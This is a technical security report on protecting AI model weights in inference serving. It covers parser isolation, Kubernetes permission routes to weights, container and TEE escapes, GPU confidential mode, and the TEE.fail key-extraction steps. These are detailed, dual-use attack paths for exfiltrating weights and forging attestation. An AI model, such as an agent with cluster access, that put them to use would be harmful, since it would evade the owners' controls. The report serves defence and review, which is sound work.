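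Decoding images in a sandbox adds somewhat more overhead. The server passes each file to a small process that can only return pixels and has no access to the network, credentials or other files. An uncompressed 1080p image takes up 1920 × 1080 × 3 bytes, or 6.2 MB, and copying it at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 milliseconds. Starting a new process for each file would probably take longer. Reusing processes avoids that delay, but an attacker who takes over a decoder could then see the next user's image.

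#### A separate parsing service

vLLM's rendering server, which can run on a different machine from the engine, processes media as well as text, so the engine can receive token numbers and arrays of pixel values. These arrays are bulky. At four bytes per value, a full-resolution 1080p image takes up 25 MB, and the text encoding that vLLM uses for arrays adds a third. The resulting 33 MB needs about 11 milliseconds on a 25-gigabit link.

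vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* explains that streaming the answer can require much more data transfer and processing. The rendering server keeps no state between calls, so the client has to resend context with each piece of the answer. For plain text, a few recent tokens are enough. If the server also has to pick out tool calls or the model's reasoning, every call includes the whole prompt and all the output so far. Streaming a 1,000-token answer to a 100,000-token prompt one token at a time then means sending at least 100 million token IDs, or roughly 600 MB. The processing work can grow with the cube of the answer's length.

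vLLM describes this as a deliberately minimal first version, and later ones may well be cheaper. The engine can also parse the output itself, which avoids the traffic. But then code that reads text the user can influence through the prompt is back on the machine with the weights.

Operators can also move the media encoder, the part of the model that turns images into embeddings, to a separate server. *EAServe*, a 2026 paper, describes running this encode stage on its own pool of GPUs, ahead of prefill and decode. An encoder server needs to hold only a small part of the model's weights, because language models are orders of magnitude larger than vision encoders, according to vLLM's *Disaggregated Encoder*. However, the example commands in SGLang's *EPD Disaggregation* give the encoder server the path of the entire model, so an operator who wants to keep the other weights off that server has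 to prepare a smaller set of files for it.

This separation can make a service faster. LMSYS's *Heterogeneous CPU + GPU EPD Disaggregation to Boost VLM Serving* (2026) compared running separate encoders on GPUs alone with running them on both GPUs and CPUs. With eight 1080p images per request and one to two requests per second, adding CPUs improved throughput and the slowest waits for a first token by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra hardware. NVIDIA finds that separate encoders reduce the wait only when encoding takes enough work to outweigh the overhead of coordination and transfers. *A Matter of Stages* (November 2026) likewise concludes that the benefit depends on the model, the workload and the hardware.

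In Dynamo's vLLM version, the separate encode worker handles only images. Video still goes to the prefill worker, and if prefill and decode run separately, the decode worker loads it again. A bug like CVE-2026-22778 would therefore still let an attacker run code on machines that hold the language model, even though the architecture diagram shows a separate encoder.

#### A strict message format

Replacing pickle with a format that can only express data, such as JSON or msgpack, closes the ShadowMQ route. vLLM's V1 engine uses msgpack between the front end and the engine core. The change can be quick in a small codebase. Modular made it soon after Oligo's report, but vLLM's developers considered it too invasive for their old engine.

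The format should restrict the contents as well. Suppose a prompt has N tokens t₁ to t_N from a vocabulary of size V, and media item j occupies ℓⱼ positions starting at oⱼ, counted from zero. The engine should accept the message only if

0 ≤ tᵢ < V, oⱼ + ℓⱼ ≤ oⱼ₊₁ and oⱼ + ℓⱼ ≤ N

for every token and every media item, and if each array has the expected shape and number type. vLLM's protocol code rejects negative token numbers, overlapping media positions and positions beyond the end of the prompt. Such checks matter even for plain text. Rapid7 describes a flaw in vLLM versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0, in which a prompt that spelled out an image placeholder made the worker look for image data that did not exist, and crash.

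The same protocol also has a field for raw media, which the engine's server loads itself, and two fields for cache transfers that accept arbitrary settings. A proxy in front of the engine can remove the raw media field and fill in the cache-transfer fields itself. The proxy also has to limit which functions the front end may call, because msgpack can carry requests to run methods on the workers, not just prompts.

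#### Memory-safe parsers

Rewriting parsers in a language such as Rust would prevent most overflows, but it is the remedy that takes the most work. vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)* describes a Rust replacement for the Python serving layer, with the engine still in Python. This replacement would not by itself have stopped CVE-2026-22778, because Python is already largely memory-safe and the overflow was in a C library that the Python code called. An operator would need memory-safe decoders for every format the service accepts, and few teams could write a video decoder that is both safe and fast. Memory-safe decoders would also not have helped against pickle or the disagreement between link parsers, which are errors of logic.

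### How to check the separation

A diagram of the intended design can't settle whether the separation works, because fallbacks and default settings may send files to the engine anyway. A reviewer can test a running copy of the service:

1. Send an image, a sound file and a video as links to a web server that the reviewer controls, and trace each download to the machine that made it. No machine that holds language model weights should appear.
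2. Stop the parsing service and send the media again. The requests should fail. Dynamo's workers can fall back to processing the original media when the transfer of finished arrays fails, so an answer at this point means that the engine still has a decoder.
3. Log in to the parsing container and try to read the model files, the storage bucket and the metadata service. Then try every port on the engine's machine. Only the one for generation requests should respond.
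4. List the libraries that the weight-holding processes have loaded. If FFmpeg or OpenCV is among them, remove it from the image and see what breaks.
5. Send the engine token numbers that are too large, arrays of the wrong shape and a message with raw media. It should refuse all of them and continue to serve other users.
6. Search the code that receives messages for pickle and similar formats, including in optional features, since SGLang's flaws were in parts that many operators never enable.

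The first two tests should use every media type the service accepts, because an engine may send images to one machine and video to another.

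## Who can start, change or inspect a serving process

Separating the parsing code from the engine helps only if nobody can start another program on the engine's side. In a large service, an orchestrator starts the programs, and many accounts can give it instructions, including those of engineers, release scripts and monitoring tools. An attacker with the right account can reach the weights without finding a bug in the model server.

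In its annual survey, CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, found that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, note that clusters built like scientific supercomputers often use a scheduler called SLURM. SLURM's permissions grant much the same powers under different names.

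### How Kubernetes starts a model server

A Kubernetes cluster consists of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that decides what they run. A model server starts roughly like this:

1. A deployment pipeline (the scripts that release new versions) sends a description of the pod to the Kubernetes API server, which has nothing to do with vLLM's process of the same name. The description lists the container image, the command to run, the storage to attach, the secrets to supply and the number of accelerators.
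2. Admission controllers check the description and may alter it. The API server then saves it in a database called etcd.
3. The scheduler picks a node with enough free accelerators.
4. The kubelet, an agent on that node, attaches the storage, supplies the secrets and has the container runtime download the image from a registry.
5. A device plug-in assigns accelerators to the container, and the chip vendor's tools make the drivers available inside it.
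6. If the server crashes, the kubelet restarts it. If the whole node fails, the control plane starts a replacement elsewhere.

The orchestrator can do all of this without reading a weight file, but whoever writes the description decides which code runs with the weight storage attached.

Kubernetes restricts users through roles. A role lists the verbs, such as get or create, that an account may apply to kinds of object, such as pods or secrets. It can cover the whole cluster or a single namespace, a named section of the cluster. Programs also have accounts, called service accounts.

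### From a permission to the weights

The shortest route requires only the right to create pods in the model's namespace. The attacker submits a pod that attaches the model server's storage volume and copies the files somewhere else. The pod doesn't need an accelerator. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that this right implicitly grants access to the namespace's secrets and volumes, and the permissions of every service account in it. It describes boundaries within a namespace as weak. So anyone who can start a test job in the model server's namespace effectively has the model server's access.

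An attacker who can edit an existing deployment can swap its image, and the orchestrator will roll the new program out to every replica. If the deployment refers to the image by a tag such as "latest", an attacker may only need to overwrite the tag in the registry and wait for a restart. Referring to the image by its hash prevents this, because the container runtime rejects an image that doesn't match.

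Engineers also open shells in running containers to diagnose server problems. In a typical vLLM container, such a shell runs under the server's user account and can read the model directory. Kubernetes can also add a temporary debugging container to a running pod. The kubelet can checkpoint a container by saving its memory to the node's disk, which would capture any weights still in CPU memory.

Secrets are another route to the weights, since they may include the password for the weight storage or the key to an encrypted volume. Permission to list or watch secrets reveals their contents, just as permission to read them does. The blogger zwindler (2026) points out in *nodes/proxy GET* that the official installation package for Rook-Ceph, a storage system, gave one service account access to every secret in the cluster. The same account could also run commands in other pods, although most people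 would have labelled it only "storage" on a diagram.

### A read-only permission that runs commands

Rook-Ceph's service account could run commands because it had a permission called nodes/proxy. Many monitoring tools have it too, because for years they needed it to collect metrics from the kubelet on each node. Operators typically granted it with only the verb get, which looks harmless.

The kubelet also has an endpoint that runs commands in containers. A client can use it over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that begins with an HTTP GET request. The security researcher Graham Helton showed that the kubelet checks for the get permission when the connection opens and doesn't check again before it runs the command. When Helton sent the same kind of command as a POST request, the kubelet refused it.

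An attacker needs the monitoring tool's token and network access to the kubelet's port. Kubernetes' audit log doesn't record commands sent this way. Helton found 69 installation packages that mention the permission, though some use it only when the operator turns on an optional feature. The Kubernetes project closed the report, saying the behaviour was intended.

Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, made narrower kubelet permissions generally available, so a monitoring tool can read metrics without being able to run commands (Kubernetes, 2026). But existing `nodes/proxy` grants keep working after the upgrade, and an operator has to find and replace them. Until then, a metrics collector with such a grant can access the weights on every node it can reach, even though it needs neither weights nor prompts.

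### Ways around the API server

Roles and audit logs apply only to requests that go through the API server, and the Kubernetes developers list several ways to bypass it. Any client certificate that etcd trusts gives full access to the etcd database, and this typically includes certificates issued for health checks. With such a certificate, an attacker can read secrets or create workloads. A program with access to the container runtime's socket on a node can start containers there or interact with running ones.

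Someone who can write to a certain directory on a node can also start a "static pod", which the kubelet runs without the API server's approval. If the pod's namespace name is invalid, the pod doesn't appear in the API. Static pods can't mount the cluster's secrets, but they can mount the node's directories, and a loader may have left a copy of the weights in one of them.

Guo and Tomlinson add the baseboard management controller, which few software diagrams include. This is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system, can install firmware, and controls how the machine boots. In the draft's four-zone layout, these controllers connect to the management zone, while models run in the computing zone. A boundary between the two does little to protect the weights from an intruder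 in the management zone, because that zone exists to configure the machines in the computing zone.

### Flaws in container runtimes

All the routes so far rely on access that somebody granted, perhaps carelessly. A flaw in the container software can give comparable access to a program that has no permissions in the cluster.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. While a container starts, the toolkit runs a set-up program on the host with administrator rights. In versions up to 1.17.7, this program inherited environment variables from the container image. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load the library it names. An attacker could therefore put a malicious library in an image, set LD_PRELOAD to its path, and have the host run the code as administrator. Wiz's researchers did this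 with a three-line build file.

The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and was the second of its kind that Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a July 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation. An attacker has to get somebody to run the malicious image, so the danger is greatest in clouds that run customers' containers. A developer that lets researchers run experimental images on the same hosts as production models has a similar problem.

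A bug in the host's kernel can also break the isolation between containers and the host. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported one that lets a program in a container become administrator of the host. Exploit code was already public, and Ubuntu 26.04 had no patch.

Wiz sensibly recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine, but virtual machines have flaws too. A month later, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) described a bug that exposed host memory to a guest in live sandboxes at the hosting company Vercel. Running code on the host worked only in lab tests, but reading memory may be enough to steal weights.

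The easiest precaution is to use Kubernetes' scheduling rules to keep unrelated pods off the nodes that hold weights. Some agents still have to run on every node, so the operator should install as few of them as possible.

### Administrators and their credentials

Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass every role check, so removing their roles has no effect. Other accounts can become administrators in one step. The verb "impersonate" lets an account act as another user, while "bind" and "escalate" let it grant rights it doesn't have. Stolen credentials give an outsider the same powers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an intruder collected cloud and cluster credentials from a compromised node and moved into several internal clusters.

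Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as potential insiders because they act autonomously. If an agent repairs failed deployments overnight, its account belongs in the diagram alongside the human administrators' accounts.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company handled administrator access to its research clusters in June 2024. The clusters ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the paper does not cover the systems that serve customers. Access to storage containing weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. Merging code into the deployment branch also required several approvals, and OpenAI restricted who could create or trigger infrastructure pipelines. Admission policies limited container privileges, and some higher-risk tasks ran in gVisor, a container runtime with extra isolation. OpenAI used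 GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people requesting access, and humans checked the result.

These measures are sensible, and few developers had described theirs in as much detail at the time. But OpenAI did not explain who could start a workload with the weight storage already attached. Unless the rules for creating workloads are equally strict, someone could reach the weights that way without the approval required for direct access to storage.

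### If only an attested image gets the key

An operator may reply that none of these accounts matter if a key service releases the decryption key only to an attested image. The orchestrator can then start, move and stop model servers while handling only encrypted weights.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes such a system, built on the open-source project Confidential Containers. Each pod runs in its own small virtual machine inside a TEE, and an outside key broker releases the key to the TEE only after it passes attestation. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks the container image itself, so the host can't alter the image on the way.

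*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a paper from the company Confidential.ai, assumes that the control plane and the operator's staff are hostile. In one version of its design, the whole node is a confidential virtual machine. A program inside it compares the hash of every container image with a signed list and refuses to start any image not on it. Keys never enter Kubernetes' secrets or environment variables. The design also works with rented Kubernetes services, where the customer cannot attest the control plane.

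This is a strong argument. A pod that attaches the weight volume gets ciphertext, an altered image has the wrong hash, and an attacker who reads every secret in the cluster still doesn't have the key. Someone who escapes from a neighboring container and gains administrator access to the host finds encrypted memory.

The memory overhead of Confidential Containers is tolerable for large models. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), a host with 64 GB of memory has room for only about 30 pods under Confidential Containers, or roughly 2 GB each. That would be inconvenient for a company running hundreds of small services, but it is negligible for a model server that fills a host with a terabyte of memory.

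The orchestrator still controls whether the service runs. Both NVIDIA and Asad et al. exclude availability from their guarantees, since an operator can always shut down a pod or refuse to schedule it.

The scheduler also chooses which machine runs the model server, which can affect confidentiality. Asad and colleagues assume that people with physical access to the machine can be trusted, and they cite recent attacks on TEEs by people with such access. They also note that current TEEs don't fully prevent leaks through timing. An attacker who controls the scheduler could move the model server to a machine that an accomplice can physically access, or start a program on the same machine to spy on it. The key service can make this harder by checking which machine is requesting the key.

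The orchestrator can start an older image that is still on the approved list. This is called the "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. If the list still includes an image with vLLM 0.14.0 and the service runs a video model, an attacker who controls the cluster can start that image, wait for it to obtain the decryption key, and exploit the video flaw CVE-2026-22778. The attacker's code then runs inside the TEE, normally in the same container as the decrypted weights.

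| Component | Route to the weights in an ordinary cluster | What it can still do if only an approved, attested workload gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API server, etcd | Start any pod with the weight volume attached | Stop, move or roll back the service |
| Admission controllers | Add a container or change the command in any pod | Block pods from starting |
| Kubelet, other node agents | Run commands in containers; read the node's files | Stop the pod; but a kubelet inside the confidential virtual machine is part of the code to trust |
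| Accelerator plug-ins and toolkit | Run code on the host as administrator | Withhold accelerators; but any part inside the virtual machine can reach the weights |
| Image registry | Replace an image that has only a tag | Withhold images |
| Deployment pipeline | Release an altered image | The same, if it can also approve images |
| Autoscaler | Start more copies; change the image if it may edit the whole deployment | Start or stop copies |
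| Monitoring agents | Run commands through nodes/proxy | Collect metrics, if the virtual machine refuses commands |
| Administrators | All of the above | All of the above, including the weights if they control the approvals |

### What has to be true

The last column assumes, among other things, that the operator has set up attestation to cover the containers. The dstack paper criticises Confidential Containers because it attests the virtual machine's operating system but not the content of the container images or the pod's description. A key service could then verify that a trusted kernel is running, but not what is running on it. Asad and colleagues describe a remedy in which the measured part of the virtual machine includes a policy that rejects unauthorised images. Two clusters that both use "confidential containers" may therefore offer very different protection, and a reviewer has to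 check the policy.

The policy has to fix the command, its arguments, the environment and the attached storage as well as the image's hash, because a pod description can replace an image's usual command and environment variables. An approved vLLM image contains a Python interpreter, so an attacker who controls the description could use that image to run a few lines of Python that request the key and print the weights.

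The virtual machine must also refuse debugging sessions. An image check doesn't block them, because the shell opens inside a container that has already passed the check.

The orchestrator's administrators must not control the approvals. If they can sign images or edit the key's policy, they can approve a program that copies the weights. They also must not control where the key broker runs. If it ran as an ordinary pod in the same cluster, which would be convenient, an administrator could open a shell in the broker instead of the model server.

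Even a careful policy depends on correct software at the boundary. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, tested four systems that run containers in TEEs, with an automated tool that exercises their interfaces. They found twelve new bugs, including memory corruption and rollback. The interfaces to Kubernetes and the container runtime often weakened the protection even though the hardware's isolation held. Three of the four systems use Intel's process-sized enclaves, which are poorly suited to running a large model on GPUs. The fourth is Confidential Containers, which makes the results relevant here, but the twelve bugs can't all be counted as flaws in GPU serving.

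Until someone has confirmed these conditions for a particular cluster, its orchestrator belongs inside the weight boundary. There is no official checklist for confirming them. Guo and Tomlinson state that AI data centres lack established security standards. Their draft recommends human approval before a model goes into production, but it doesn't specify who should be able to start workloads.

### Checking a cluster

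A reviewer can settle most of this with two lists of accounts. Let C be the accounts that can create, change or enter workloads in the serving namespace, and A the accounts that can approve an image. In a cluster with attested release, the goal is

C ∩ A = ∅

No account should be on both lists. In an ordinary cluster, an account needs only to be on C to take the weights, and the only remedy is to remove accounts from that list.

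1. Compile C by asking the cluster what each account may do, because the names of roles can mislead. Include the right to open shells and to add debugging containers.
2. Add the accounts that can get those rights indirectly. These include any with "bind", "escalate" or "impersonate", with nodes/proxy, or with the right to create tokens for service accounts. Anyone who can change admission controllers, log in to a node or use an etcd certificate belongs there too.
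3. Compile A from everyone who can sign an image, edit the approved list, change the key's policy or merge code into the branch that the pipeline builds from.
4. Compare the lists by person as well as by account, since an engineer may have one account on each. The deployment pipeline is a likely overlap, because a single service account often builds the image, registers its hash and deploys it. A separate system, with a second person's approval, should register the hash.
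5. Test the result with an account from C. Start an approved image with a shell as its command, open a shell in a running server, and start an image from last year. With attested release, none of these attempts should produce readable weights.
6. Repeat the first two steps whenever someone installs a package in the cluster, since packages bring their own roles. Look for leftover roles of former staff at the same time. Kubernetes assigns rights by user name, so a new account with a deleted user's name inherits whatever rights that user had.

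## What the hardware protects: accelerator memory, links and other tenants

Attested key release can put the orchestrator outside the weight boundary, but the model server still has to decrypt the weights. After that, only the hardware keeps the plaintext from whoever controls the rest of the machine, and it protects the plaintext much better in some places than in others.

### Where the plaintext is while a model serves

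A serving model's weights sit unencrypted in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The weights cross PCIe, the link between the host's processor and its accelerators, mainly once, at startup. Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 gigabytes per second during loading, on a link that can carry 32. Traffic was much lower after loading, when the link carries little besides commands, prompts and output tokens. The host's memory also holds the weights during loading, and for longer if the operator uses a caching loader.

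GPUs that share a model send each other activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer. These travel over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs), or over InfiniBand or Ethernet between machines. The same links carry any weights that workers copy from one another. Activations are mostly a risk to users' privacy, since reconstructing weights from them would take far more work than copying the weight file.

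### What confidential mode covers

In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe link stops the host from reading the protected region of an NVIDIA GPU's memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole register space, about 4.2 million addresses, with the mode off and on. With it off, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 addresses. NVIDIA hasn't published what those registers do.

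The GPU's copy engines encrypt all data that leaves the protected region for unprotected memory. The GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the region before a reset makes the memory visible to the host again. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that confidential computing mode disables a common hardware debugging port and limits the server's baseboard management controller to basic health data. A developer mode keeps the encryption but reopens the performance counters, which can reveal what a program is doing, so production GPUs shouldn't run in it.

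For attestation, each GPU has a unique key fused into the chip at the factory. The GPU derives a second key from it and uses that key to sign 64 measurements of firmware and configuration for comparison with NVIDIA's reference values. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the bookkeeping data around them. A hostile host can therefore follow the sequence of commands and sometimes repeat or drop one, but it cannot learn the weights this way.

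None of this encrypts HBM. Jain and colleagues argue that encryption would slow every memory access too much. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also describes HBM as unencrypted, including on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell's B100 introduced HBM encryption, but the paper includes no test of this because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode. The two later accounts seem more reliable.

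The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is an exception. According to NVIDIA's release notes, this GPU encrypts traffic to and from its memory chips, which sit outside the GPU's package, where a probe is much easier to attach. For Vera Rubin, the newest platform, NVIDIA advertises protection across the full rack, and StorageReview reports that data on every bus is encrypted. Both descriptions concern links, so a designer should assume that the weights in Rubin's HBM are plaintext too.

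| Platform | Host to GPU | GPU to GPU | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | None | 1 GPU |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | Encrypted | Plaintext | 8 GPUs and 4 switches |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | None | 1 GPU |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

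In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, the NVLink switches are trusted, and NVIDIA's attestation covers them as well as the GPUs. Blackwell's switches carry only ciphertext and are outside the trust boundary. Confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between racks, which crosses an ordinary network. The 144-GPU decode unit that DeepSeek described in 2025 would need more than one rack even on Vera Rubin, so an operator of such a unit has to encrypt the traffic between racks separately.

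Other vendors have published much less about their accelerators. For example, *OpenPcc* notes that Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's confidential virtual machines with Google's TPU chips, but that the code is closed and outsiders can't inspect the programs.

### CloakLM and attackers outside the serving software

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM (June 2026) for developers who rent GPUs. They consider attackers in three positions outside the developer's virtual machine, and confidential mode helps against each to a different degree.

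| Attacker | Possible route to the weights | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring host or virtual machine | Reads GPU memory over a badly separated network, or through idle PCIe capacity with a modified driver | The firewall blocks reads of the protected region |
| Another tenant's GPU on the same fabric | Reads a peer's memory over NVLink or a shared network | Encrypts NVLink on Blackwell and Rubin, but not the wider network |
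| Someone with physical access | Records PCIe traffic or attaches instruments to the GPU | Encrypts PCIe, but leaves HBM in plaintext |

All three get raw bytes without a record of which bytes belong to which weight matrix. Normally this hardly matters, because PyTorch and vLLM place weights in long contiguous blocks, in layer order. CloakLM breaks up this arrangement in software by loading the layers in random order and scattering their 2-megabyte memory pages across HBM. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over the link. The GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, still let the model server read the right data.

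The CloakLM tests used L40S GPUs and models with 8 to 30 billion weights. CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges with contiguous physical pages from over 90% to under 3%. An attacker who knew the architecture and had one correct input and output could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB over PCIe from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still short for an attacker who already has the access needed to copy it.

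The defence had no measurable effect on response times as long as it reshuffled the pages at most once every 1,000 or so steps. The dummy traffic slowed loading by 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-weight model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-weight one. If that rate held, a trillion-weight model would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

These results show that the shuffling resists one fairly simple attack, which grouped contiguous pages and tried different orders. A better attack could work out which pages belong together from statistical patterns in the weights. GPUs also commonly keep their page tables in their own memory, so a complete dump might include the map needed to undo the shuffling. Jain and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read that map. Their test of PCIe snooping used simulated traffic and a small image classifier, so it gives little evidence about language models.

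CloakLM may be worthwhile on GPUs without a confidential mode, but its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". A component that can read HBM is still weight-capable with CloakLM running, and the weight graph should mark it that way.

### Cheap attacks on the processor's memory

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on a TEE in the host's CPU, and in 2025 researchers defeated both Intel's and AMD's TEEs with cheap equipment. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, used an interposer costing less than 50 euros to make several addresses lead to the same place in memory. Another attack, WireTap, only observed the memory traffic. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), both methods were specific to an older server platform with DDR4 memory.

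Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, which they disclosed in October 2025. It needs less than $1,000 of mostly second-hand equipment, physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack exploits the fact that the memory encryption is deterministic:

C = E(K, a, m)

The ciphertext C depends only on the memory key K, the address a and the data m. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus both times. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repeats, and that is enough to steal a signing key:

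1. The attacker changes the host's kernel so that the secret data lands on the memory module with the interposer, and empties the processor's cache so that reads have to cross the bus.
2. To sign a message, the TEE processes a secret one-time number k a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a table.
3. The attacker records the ciphertext of every table entry, then watches which ones the TEE reads. Each read reveals a few bits of k.
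4. With k, the signature (r, s), the message's hash h and a public constant n, the attacker calculates the private key d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n.

In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues used a single signature to extract the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. With it, they could sign any report on a computer with no TEE protection. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also ran AI workloads unprotected while passing NVIDIA's checks, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real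 attack.

Intel replied that such attacks remain outside its threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same answer and states that AMD plans no mitigations. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection from interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among NVIDIA's goals and excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA leaves it to the CPU vendors to encrypt the host's memory, and they do not promise protection from interposers.

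*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains the assumption behind these replies. The design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine but distrusts whoever runs its hypervisor, although in a cloud these are usually the same company. Its trust in the physical host isn't absolute, since AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate memory addresses at startup, in response to a 2024 attack.

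Attestation can also fail without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Asad and colleagues report that an attack of this kind on first-generation SEV-SNP chips let an attacker forge attestation reports.

### What a forged report does to the boundary

A thief doesn't need to attack the operator's own machines. After copying the encrypted weights and the wrapped key from storage, they can buy a server of a suitable type, extract its attestation key, and sign a report containing the approved measurements and their own public key. If the key management system (KMS) checks only the signature and the measurements, it will send them the decryption key. In the graph, anyone who can reach the KMS and read the storage bucket then has a path to the weights.

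An attacker inside the data centre could instead try to extract the decryption key from the TEE's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from a protected program this way. Reading the weights themselves would be harder, because recognising repeated ciphertexts works best for data with few possible values.

Replacing the memory encryption would require new processors. Until then, the best defence is for the KMS to check which machine is making the request as well as what software it is running. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the machines sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. An attestation key stolen from a machine the organisation has not certified fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip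 it came from. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. A developer with a fixed set of servers could give the KMS a list of permitted processors. The list should also include each GPU's identity and the server it belongs to, since the attackers used an attestation from a GPU elsewhere. Anyone who can edit the list or sign the certificates belongs inside the weight boundary.

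These checks assume that nobody can tamper with the listed machines. The data centre's locks, cameras and staff therefore help protect the weights, even in a design that treats every program on the host as hostile.

### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal performance in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential inference, measured effects ranging from a 1% slowdown to more than twice the wait for each token. Both tested Blackwell B300 GPUs, and the results are compatible.

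| Test on B300 GPUs | Serving software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA: Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | SGLang, tuned for confidential mode | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean: best case | TensorRT-LLM, tuned | About 1% longer per token |
| Verma and Drean: Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, 8 requests | vLLM, not tuned | 11% less throughput with long prompts, 22% with short ones |
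| Verma and Drean: Kimi K2.6 on 8 GPUs, 32 requests | vLLM, not tuned | 49% longer per token |
| Verma and Drean: the same, 1 request | vLLM, not tuned | 118% longer per token |

Arithmetic on the GPU costs nothing extra, because HBM stays in plaintext. The slowdown comes from fixed delays whenever the CPU and GPU, or two GPUs, communicate. If a step normally takes time T and involves n such exchanges, each with an added delay τ, the relative slowdown is roughly

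n × τ / T

Starting one operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds with the mode on and 7.4 with it off, so a thousand starts could add as much as 18.6 milliseconds to a single step. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of operations and starting it with one command. Exchanges between GPUs are harder to avoid. Each takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer with the mode on, so a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would take 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds longer per token. Larger batches help because they increase T while n stays about the same.

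Tuning accounts for much of the remaining difference. After each token, the GPU sends the result back to the CPU, and in confidential mode this small transfer can hold up the scheduler. The tuned versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM move the wait to a separate thread. NVIDIA's baseline left out an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so operators who normally use it might lose more performance than NVIDIA's table suggests. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test only once per setting, so small differences in their figures mean little.

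They suggest allowing for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell when planning a busy service with untuned software. That is a considerable loss for a large fleet, but most of it seems avoidable with better software. Attestation adds almost nothing to the loss because a machine normally does it once, at startup.

### Sharing hardware with other tenants

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that models stay protected even on shared or multi-tenant infrastructure. Whether that protection is enough for valuable weights depends on what the tenants share. A tenant here is anyone who can run their own code on the hardware, including a colleague with an experimental container, but not customers who only send prompts to the same model server.

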